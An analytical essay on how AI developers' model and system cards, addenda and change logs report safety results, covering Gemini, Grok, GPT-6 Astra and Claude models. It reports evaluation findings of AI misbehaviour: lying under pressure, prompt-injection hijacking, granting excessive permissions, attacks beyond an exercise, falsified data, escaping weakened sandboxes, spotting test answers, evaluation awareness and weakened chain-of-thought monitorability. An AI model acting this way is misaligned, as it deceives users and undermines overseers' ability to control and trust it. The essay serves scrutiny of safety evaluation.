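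Google's Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access to the model on 13 October 2026, the same date as its card in Google's list. The blogger thezvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in the card. In thezvi's summary, the card covers the usual topics: data sources, chips, software, channels, benchmarks, intended uses, limitations, safety policies and red teaming. Thezvi sums up the scores for safety, tone and refusals as "number is better".

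In its earlier assessment of severe risk, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level, but thezvi reports that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds.

The card has therefore grown by about three-quarters in eleven months, but it is still much the same kind of document. Most of the new detail is in a separate report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is 217 pages long by thezvi's count. Its part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone has more pages than the whole Gemini 3 Pro card.

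### Meta and xAI

In 2024, Meta described Llama 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a research paper of about 90 pages. Its substantial safety section includes trials of whether the model helped people plan chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta published a model card that covers weapons, child safety and cyberattacks in a few paragraphs. Fortune found the card similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that AI safety experts criticised both. The loss of detail matters more for Llama because it is an open-weight model.

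xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August 2025, takes up seven pages plus references. It is about as long as the Gemini 3 Pro card, but xAI used the space differently. Training gets one paragraph, and most of the rest is about safety, with actual rates:

- Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests. With jailbreaks added, the rate was 1 percent at most.
- It went along with 14 percent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, the test for AI agents.
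- Hidden instructions in other material hijacked it in 2 percent of attempts.
- It lied in 43 percent of cases on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it believes.
- On text questions from a test of practical virology, it scored 60 percent through the programming interface and 71 percent in the consumer version. Human experts score 22.1 percent.

xAI rounds these figures to the nearest percent, so a rate of zero on thousands of requests could still include a dozen or more failures. The company wrote the harmful requests itself and had another model grade the answers. It bases its claim that Grok 4 is worse at hacking than a human professional partly on outside tests, but it doesn't name the tester or give the results.

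Still, these numbers are useful in ways that Google's safety table is not. A reader can see that a 43 percent dishonesty rate is high without knowing how an earlier Grok did, and can compare the numbers with those in later cards. The AgentHarm rate was 14 percent for Grok 4 and 30 percent for Grok 4.20 the following April. The two tests may have differed in their details, but a reader has good reason to ask xAI what happened.

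xAI also gives an overall judgement, that Grok 4 with its safeguards presents a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. The evidence for this is mixed. xAI writes that the model's expert-level biology knowledge is its area of highest concern, and it relies on filters and on standing instructions to the model to contain the danger. The card has no separate score for how well the biology filters work.

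### How well the defence of short cards holds up

The best argument for short cards is that a developer can write one for every version. Google's 2026 list has 16 Gemini cards, some of them for audio or image models, and the company could hardly produce a 217-page report in place of each. A developer can also disclose important news sooner in a short card. Google disclosed the alert on weapons in August, in the 3.7 Flash card, whereas a report on the whole model family might have come months later. The cross-references do little to weaken this argument, and they probably make it easier for Google to publish cards this often.

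They do more to weaken the claim that people will actually read a short card. A programmer can find the input limits and knowledge cutoff of 3.7 Flash within a minute, but a company lawyer checking acceptable use has to go through five cards to reach a paragraph of about 80 words. Google already copies a good deal of text from one card to the next, so it could copy that paragraph too and still keep the 3.7 Flash card short, or at least link directly to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

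Defenders can also point out that short cards with a fixed layout are easy to compare. Google's Flash cards have nearly the same fields in the same order, and some benchmark scores stay the same between cards. 3.6 Flash has 78.0 percent on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both the July and August cards, though Gemini 3.1 Pro has 70.3 percent on that test in May and 73.8 percent in July. The safety results can't be compared from card to card because they are given as changes instead of actual rates, even though a column of rates would take up no more room.

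Google notes at the top of each card that it may revise the text, and these cards have no change log. If Google rewrites the Gemini 3 Pro card, readers who follow the chain of references from the 3.7 Flash card will find the new text and have no easy way to tell what the description was when 3.7 Flash came out.

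## Long system cards

OpenAI's and Anthropic's longer system cards include much of what Google's short cards leave out, including more of the actual failure rates and a dated list of revisions, but their length is a drawback. Thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that Anthropic's card for those models is 319 pages long and admitted to skipping parts of it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.

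### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September. It is a single web page, with nearly 20,000 words before the tests of hacking ability begin.

| Part, in order | What it covers | Figures and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Safety overview | The seven findings that OpenAI considers most important | None |
| Data and training | A general description, without quantities | None |
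| Internal deployment | Controls on the use of Astra inside OpenAI | None |
| Model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations | Everyday harms, jailbreaks, prompt injection, medical answers and factual errors | 6 figures, 7 tables |
| Alignment | Whether the model respects limits and is honest about its work | 15 figures, 1 table |
| Monitorability | Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions | 20 figures, 2 tables |
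| Preparedness | Severe risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | 4 figures and 7 tables on biology alone |

A section on safeguards comes after the capability tests, and appendices cover later products. Alignment and monitorability together get more than three times as much text as the four parts on everyday harms, and biology also gets more than those four parts. None of the ten numbered sections in the table covers general ability at coding or mathematics, so a customer comparing models for ordinary work needs another source.

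OpenAI gives many results as actual rates, alongside the rates for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. In prompt-injection tests by the security company Gray Swan, for instance, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded an estimated 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27 percent against Sol. Many of OpenAI's own test prompts are deliberately difficult, and the company warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use.

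Readers need details about the biology tests to interpret the results. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help beginners with known biological threats, and based each test's threshold on the performance of human experts. Astra sometimes refuses to answer, which makes it look less knowledgeable than it is, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct.

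| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On the third test, Astra scores below the threshold by one method and above it by the other. OpenAI used the higher scores, counted three of the four tests as above the threshold, and treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. If the card gave only the verdict, readers would not know how much depended on how refusals were treated.

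OpenAI also discloses faults in its tests. It retired one on protein binding partly because a variable name in the test environment revealed that each question had a single right answer, and some versions of the model still in training had detected this. Astra got a perfect score on a public hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of the old vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version of the benchmark from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

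### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary starts with severe risks under the Responsible Scaling Policy, then covers cyberattacks, everyday harms and agentic safety (how the model behaves when it uses tools and carries out tasks). This order is fairly new. The abstract of the Opus 4.6 card, published in February, began with the model's capabilities and then turned to safety.

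The summary consists mostly of verdicts and comparisons with earlier Claude models. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, partly because it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for new weapons. Its measures of automated AI research do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and outside testing was consistent with this. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to its August 2026 risk report for the argument.

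Anthropic also includes unfavourable results in the summary. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on requests about tracking people and running influence operations. In tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious requests least often.

Card length also varies between OpenAI and Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Thezvi complained that OpenAI's card for that model was "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops".

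### Following one result from test to release

OpenAI's third point in the overview is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The alignment section has enough detail to examine that claim.

OpenAI started with work its staff had done with Codex, its coding agent. It selected tasks whose conversation and files it could recover and in which the agent had used at least one tool. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses.

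OpenAI's monitor then rated each final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Result on 54,218 matched tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
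| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Because OpenAI gives the counts, a reader can estimate how much of the difference could be chance. Astra had 34/73, or 0.47, times as many serious flags as Sol. If the flags are independent of one another, an approximate 95 percent interval for the true ratio is

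0.47 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73)), or about 0.31 to 0.70.

The true reduction is therefore probably between 30 and 69 percent. This calculation is rough because both models worked on the same tasks, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The simulation could also be unrealistic. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would have led it to do so half the time, so the simulation was fairly convincing but not perfect.

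Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, which is good evidence against this explanation, though the check can't rule out suspicions that the model didn't write down.

The monitorability section raises another doubt, because some of the drop in flags could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting, and found that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. For the two models to be equally prone to serious misbehaviour, the monitor would have to catch Astra's cases less than half as often as Sol's. OpenAI says it interprets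 its alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring, but does not estimate how those limits affect the flag count.

OpenAI regards the simulation mainly as an additional signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. It also reports that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and describes four serious cases. In one, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper much broader permissions than the job required.

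The result still contributed to the release decision. OpenAI writes that its alignment evaluations "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public" despite the loss of monitorability. The alignment section doesn't give a flag rate that would have changed the decision. OpenAI also says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't specified the limit.

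The same section reports less clear-cut results from outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected its behaviour.

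Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The overview includes the reduction in flags but neither of these outside results.

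### What a change log records

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had access to the model. The US government had asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview, and the company promised an updated card for general release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July.

The two cards share much of their text. The July card adds to the list of findings at the front that Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could obstruct legitimate users and gave them an easy way to retry a request on a less capable model. The preview gave outsiders nearly two weeks to read about the model before everyone could use it. OpenAI published the two cards on separate pages, so readers can compare them. It later updated the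 July card with a passage, dated 3 August, about a new way of testing prompt injection.

The Astra card is a single page that OpenAI keeps revising, so readers depend on the change log at the top. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and expanded on their limitations. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also renamed one measure that day, added examples, and removed a chart to reduce confusion.

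On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the original test wrongly. It also added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests. A week later, it added another appendix on a line of always-on agents called dots.

The log is useful because it gives dates and usually reasons for the changes. A doctor who noted a HealthBench score at launch can find out that it was wrong. But the log omits the old scores, the earlier wording and the deleted chart, so readers need a saved copy to judge the size of the changes. People who read the card in its first week, when interest in the model was presumably high, saw a version that explained less about what the alignment tests could not show.

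Anthropic's logs are sometimes more exact. The log in the Opus 4.6 card lists a change in one benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent and a note about capital letters in footnotes. A more important edit in the same log added one word to a promise about sabotage risk reports. The card had said the reports would cover "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that it was matching the wording of the original commitment. Because the log quotes both versions, readers can see that the corrected promise covers fewer models and check the explanation against the earlier card.

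Logs can also reveal significant mistakes. Anthropic first reported that the only questions from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, that it had used to train Opus 4.5 were the public training questions. It later corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test questions. The correction doesn't invalidate the published scores, which came from separate questions not used in training, but it does affect how impressive they are.

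Sometimes the system changes and the developer rewrites the card to match. For Fable 5, Anthropic updated its description of the safeguards on AI development work and removed a footnote it considered no longer relevant, about models with the earlier version. But the footnote was still relevant to anyone investigating how the model behaved at launch.

A log also omits any edits that the developer doesn't record. The Astra card and a separate page, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), contain nearly the same summary, but only the card's point about alignment ends with a sentence referring readers to the limitations of the tests, including evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it may be in a test). That sentence resembles the clarifications of 9 September. The log lists no change to the card's summary, so readers can't tell whether the sentence was there from the start.

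### Summaries for people who won't read the whole card

OpenAI's cards now regularly include a list of the most important findings. The list had five points in the GPT-5.6 preview card, six in the full card and seven in the Astra card. Astra also has a separate safety overview, which takes a few minutes to read.

Such a list gives the developer a lot of influence over what people remember. In the GPT-5.6 System Card, the first point begins with cybersecurity, and only its last sentence mentions that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted. A reader skimming the first line of each point would miss this. The Astra overview is better. OpenAI gives the decline in monitorability its own point, states it in the first line and explains why it is worrying.

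A good summary would also tell readers how strong the evidence is. The overview says that the simulation used internal tasks, but it needed one more sentence saying that OpenAI does not consider the result a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

### Whether system cards describe the system

A September 2025 paper argued that most system cards describe the model but not the system around it. If so, they leave out what is supposed to distinguish them from model cards.

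The criticism applies less to the leading cards in 2026. OpenAI describes its internal controls on Astra and a new system that monitors all use of the model with tools by outside customers. Its GPT-5.6 preview card describes classifiers that monitor the larger models' answers during generation and can stop unsafe ones. Anthropic's cards for Fable and Mythos have to cover the surrounding system, because the safeguards are the difference between the two products.

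According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, but maintained that the safeguards were just as robust.

Most of the numbers in the Astra card, however, are still about the model. OpenAI ran many of its tests of everyday harms, jailbreaks and obedience to restrictions without the safeguards that customers get. This is useful because it shows what would happen if the safeguards failed, but it can give a misleading impression of the product, as one of the few tests run both with and without safeguards shows. OpenAI gave the models tasks in simulated office software and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments. It then repeated the test with its standard instructions on when to ask the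 user for approval.

| Setup | Unintended outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unintended outcomes, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the approval instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the approval instructions, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol's rate is more than five times Astra's without the instructions, but less than three times Astra's with them. The second comparison is the relevant one for most users, and a document that covered only the model would have left it out.

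Outside testers can also find problems in the system that tests of the model alone would miss. The UK AI Security Institute found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing from the interface that customers use. In long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 percent were missing. Anyone outside OpenAI who relied on those summaries to monitor the model would have seen much less of its reasoning.

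### Whether the reassurance goes beyond the evidence

The card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, drew a different criticism the following month. The critic argued that Anthropic was in places more reassuring than its evidence justified, though not that the model was unsafe. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk as very low, based partly on behavioural tests that may not measure what they are supposed to. The model could sometimes tell when it was being tested, and the models that graded its behaviour were very similar to it, so they might share its blind spots. The critic also thought that Anthropic paid too little attention to a decline in the model's resistance to attacks when it operates a computer.

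Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found a related problem in how the card describes a change to Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people who wanted to cause harm. Now it must be able to stand in for scarce human experts, which is harder. Thezvi points out that Anthropic calls this a revision in its policy document but a clarification in the card. Calling it a clarification makes it easier to overlook that a model could reach the old threshold but not the new one.

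One reply is that much of the evidence for these criticisms comes from the card itself. Anthropic disclosed the decline in resistance to attacks, and readers can only argue that a test is weak if they know how it works. Help Net Security reports that, besides behavioural tests, Anthropic used monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, for Mythos 5.2.

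Anthropic has also become less reassuring about alignment risk. In the July card for Opus 5, it still described its earlier assessment of Fable 5 as very low risk, but in the September card for Opus 5.5 it called the risk low.

These replies don't remove the problem of evaluation awareness, which is getting worse. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement may be real, but the lower rate alone doesn't show how much of it will carry over to real use.

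Severe-risk verdicts also still depend heavily on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepts most of Anthropic's conclusions about those models but asks what score would have triggered the next biology threshold. He disputes the conclusion on AI research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that AI had made such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. That estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had named a sustained doubling as the relevant measure in its Opus 5.5 card, and METR's range includes values above and below that.

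## Addenda and updates for point releases

Between 6 August and 29 October 2026, OpenAI documented four new versions of Luna, the cheapest of its main models. A full system card for each would have repeated a lot of text, so the company instead published two updates, an addendum and an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card. What readers can learn from such documents depends on which tests the developer repeats and how closely the new version resembles the old one.

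### How an addendum works

An addendum identifies the card it supplements. The developer reruns some of the original card's tests on the new version, often those that need no human testers, and reports the scores alongside a predecessor's. For everything else, such as test methods, safeguards and outside testing, the addendum refers readers to the original card or states that an earlier conclusion still holds.

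An addendum may compare a new model with a predecessor other than the one in the parent card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) supplements the July GPT-5.6 card, but on everyday harms it compares the new models mainly with GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT users had until then. The comparison helps those users see what will change for them, but it is less useful for checking whether the July results still hold.

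Some addenda cover a new version of a general model, such as Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1. Any part of the model's behaviour could have changed, so the developer has to choose from the full range of tests. Other addenda cover a variant specialised for one kind of work, such as GPT-5.2-Codex for programming, and tests of that work matter most.

An addendum can also cover a change in the behaviour of a model already in use. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in distress. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on 27 October, more than three weeks after people began using the changed model.

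OpenAI's titles don't follow these distinctions. ConductAtlas, which keeps old versions of web pages, lists addenda for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex but system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT-5.2-Codex addendum supplements a document that is itself an "Update to GPT-5 System Card", so its readers may have to consult two earlier documents.

### What developers repeat and what they leave out

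Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4.1 in 22 pages. At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full set of severe-risk tests only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training computation that also counts better methods), or if Anthropic had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 followed Opus 4 by less than three months, and Anthropic concluded that it met neither condition.

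The company ran automated tests anyway, to track progress and check its assumptions. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 out of 42 hard software problems, up from 16.6 for Opus 4 but below the threshold of half. It solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, up from 16. Several scores on AI research tasks fell. These results fit Anthropic's description of the model as an incremental improvement, but the addendum has no estimate of the gain in effective compute, so readers can't directly check that it was less than fourfold.

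Anthropic also repeated many tests of behaviour. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4, though this time Anthropic tested only in English. In 1,160 simulated conversations, mostly extreme ones, Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25 percent less often than Opus 4. Anthropic reports that the two models were similar on malicious computer use, prompt injection and malicious coding, but gives no figures.

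Anthropic ran no trials with human participants, no expert red teaming and no new tests with outside government partners before release. It considered the outside assessments of Opus 4 still relevant. That seems reasonable given how close the automated scores were, but automated tests can't detect a change that only a skilled human tester would notice.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers two models in only four pages. Most of it reports baseline safety evaluations, and it discusses severe risks in one paragraph, without scores.

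| | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Claude 4 system card | GPT-5 system card | GPT-5.6 system card |
| Rerun | Everyday harms, bias, agent safety, alignment, cheating on tasks, automated severe-risk tests | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, image inputs; cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on near-final versions | Everyday harms, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors, biology; cybersecurity on near-final versions |
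| Carried over | Test methods, reasons for the level of protection, outside assessments | Most safeguards, High rating in biology and chemistry | Safeguards, rating below High in AI self-improvement |
| Omitted | Human trials, expert red teaming, one set of AI research tests, staff survey | Scores on severe risks, factual errors, prompt injection | One biology test, AI self-improvement tests, a section on alignment |

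### A substantial update: GPT-5.6 in August 2026

In the August update, OpenAI gave free users of ChatGPT a new default model and paying users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The July versions of Sol and Luna remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work under the same names. Anyone looking up safety results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore has to know which product they are using.

OpenAI reran its main biology tests. Sol and Luna each scored above the threshold for High on three of the four beginner-help tests that OpenAI later used for Astra. Both fell short on the fourth, which covers errors in published lab protocols and on which Sol scored 44.14 percent against a threshold of 54 percent.

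For the next level, Critical, OpenAI asks whether a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In one test, the model had to identify which of five similar proteins binds to a target, with a threshold of 30 percent. In the other, it had to design DNA sequences that beat those from a free design tool, with a threshold of 90 percent of the time. The model did not exceed the threshold on either test.

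OpenAI skipped a third Critical test, on predicting which variants of a virus's outer shell will package properly, because the model had already scored below the thresholds on the other two. A majority of the three scores had to be above their thresholds, so the third could not have changed the verdict. The July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on the skipped test, against a threshold of 0.600, and a new score would have shown whether the model was getting closer.

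The evidence on cybersecurity comes from near-final versions of the models. OpenAI says it added no training meant to improve hacking between those versions and release. Its list of cybersecurity tests includes one for the Critical level, on finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, but the update gives no score for it. OpenAI concluded that the models were below Critical because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. It ran no new tests for AI self-improvement, for similar reasons.

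The most worrying result is that Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI measured this by counting the responses that broke its policies in long conversations with simulated users. In trials with real users, however, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate the discrepancy.

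Both findings could be right, because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and most real ones aren't. But real-user trials can easily miss a moderate increase in a rare failure, and OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that such measurements have wide error bars. Suppose the old model fails in one of every 10,000 relevant conversations, and a trial includes 100,000 such conversations with each model. The old model would fail about 10 times, and a new model with a 50 percent higher failure rate would fail about 15 times. The standard error of the difference would be √(10 + 15) = 5, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The update doesn't say how large the trials were, so the online result is only weak reassurance.

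### Tracing the results for GPT-5.1 Thinking

A reader who wants every safety result for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.1 that reasons at greater length, needs three documents.

| Kind of result | Where to look | What there is for GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed text in 11 categories | GPT-5.1 addendum | Scores |
| Mental health and emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 addendum; October 2025 addendum for the origin of the tests | Scores and early measurements from real use |
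| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.1 addendum | A score of 0.967, compared with 0.974 for GPT-5 Thinking |
| Harmful requests with images | GPT-5.1 addendum | Scores in six categories |
| Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | GPT-5.1 addendum for the verdict; GPT-5 card for the original assessment | A verdict from near-final versions, without scores |
| Biology and chemistry | GPT-5 card | The old rating, with no new result |
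| Safeguards | GPT-5 card | A statement that they are largely the same |
| Prompt injection and factual errors | Not in the GPT-5.1 addendum | No result |

The published record includes no measurement of the finished GPT-5.1 Thinking on any severe risk, though OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish. The verdicts on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement rely on near-final versions as proxies. OpenAI says those versions had no plausible chance of reaching the High level, but it published no scores to support this.

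Carrying over the High rating in biology is cautious in one respect, because the model keeps the stricter safeguards whether or not it needs them. But the carried-over rating doesn't show whether the new version had moved closer to Critical, a level the addendum doesn't discuss.

The addendum is more useful on everyday harms if readers look at the numbers as well as the text. OpenAI describes "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. On its difficult test prompts, GPT-5.1 Thinking failed 25.3 percent of the time on harassment, up from 18.5 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The failure rate on sexual content involving minors rose from 4.7 to 9.9 percent, an increase the text doesn't mention separately. The addendum doesn't give the number of prompts or any margins of error, so readers can't tell how much of these increases could be due to chance.

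The model's score on mental health prompts rose sharply, from 0.466 to 0.684, but the model still failed on almost a third of them.

GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster model, scored 0.883 on mental health. Whether that is an improvement depends on which version of GPT-5 Instant it is compared with. The August 2025 version had scored 0.251, so the score rose sharply over three months. But the 3 October version, which OpenAI had changed specifically to handle such conversations better, had scored 0.944. Compared with that version, the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 percent. OpenAI gives both comparisons, but the one with the October version was more relevant to people using ChatGPT in early November.

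### How close the parents are in late 2026

OpenAI lists three addenda from late October 2026, on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra. Their relationships to their parents are quite different.

The Luna addendum covers a change OpenAI made on 29 October to the model that free users get, so that it would give shorter and less flattering answers. The addendum's title refers to a GPT-6 Luna system card, but OpenAI's list has no entry with that name. OpenAI had described Luna in the appendix to the Astra card and then in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated 7 October.

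The natural comparison is with the 7 October version, which came only three weeks earlier. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI shows these error rates only in a chart. Answers to health questions became about 12 percent shorter, and the HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. That score already accounts for length, so shorter answers alone probably don't explain the drop.

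On a mental health test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new version's standard error is about 0.97. If the old version's was similar, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. OpenAI kept the High ratings and the same safeguards. This is a good use of an addendum because the company retested what the change was likely to affect and reported the unfavourable results.

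Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, has exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. The two differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them. Astra's results on ability should therefore carry over well to Rosalind, but its results on refusals don't. On a test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, Rosalind refused 9.4 percent of questions and Astra 29.2 percent. Only organisations that OpenAI approves can use Rosalind, and this restriction has to make up for some of the missing refusals.

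OpenAI also relied on biology results from Rosalind, which has the same weights as Astra. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports eight biology tests, and the results help interpret the Astra card. On the hands-on test, counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score by almost 27 points, but raised Rosalind's only from 78.3 to 85.0 percent. Because the weights are the same, Rosalind's narrower range is probably a better estimate of Astra's knowledge. OpenAI's method of counting refusals therefore made Astra look somewhat more capable than it was, which is safer than making it look less capable.

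The previous model in this line had its own document, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Although the model received extra training on top of GPT-5.5, the card omits results outside biology, on the grounds that the two models were comparable there. It relies on the earlier model's results in those areas, so it is partly an addendum in content.

The addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra has the least obvious parent, the card for Astra. Terra came out on 26 October and replaced GPT-5.6 Terra, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*, which places it below both Sol and Astra in price and ability. The addendum probably supplements Astra's card because OpenAI treats Terra as Critical in cybersecurity and gives it Astra's safeguards, as InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports.

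As with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model's results give a cautious estimate of Terra's dangerous abilities but not of its resistance to manipulation, so Terra needs its own tests of prompt injection and of whether it respects limits. Terra may not be far behind Astra in ability anyway, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that at medium effort it matches Astra on a test of professional computer work. Readers who want to know whether Terra is safer than the model it replaced also need the GPT-5.6 card.

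Small changes can also add up. A developer might truthfully describe each of several updates as close to the last one, even though the newest version is very different from the model in the original card. A single update can also bring a large change. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 7 October document, gives Luna's score on emotional reliance among users under 18 as 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The safeguards and the High ratings stayed the same. Anthropic's old limit of six months of accumulated improvements was a sensible protection against gradual drift in dangerous abilities, because it would eventually require a full assessment even if no single release was a big step.

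### Why scores from different cards don't line up

As with Google's short cards, changing tests make it hard to track a model family's safety over time by plotting one score from each card and addendum. OpenAI warns of this in the August update and adds that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models, which may differ from the versions at launch.

Suppose a card reports that a model scored 95 percent on a test. The developer then makes the test harder, and the addendum reports 85 percent for the old model and 90 percent for the new one. A reader who compares the card's 95 with the addendum's 90 sees a drop, even though the new model is better.

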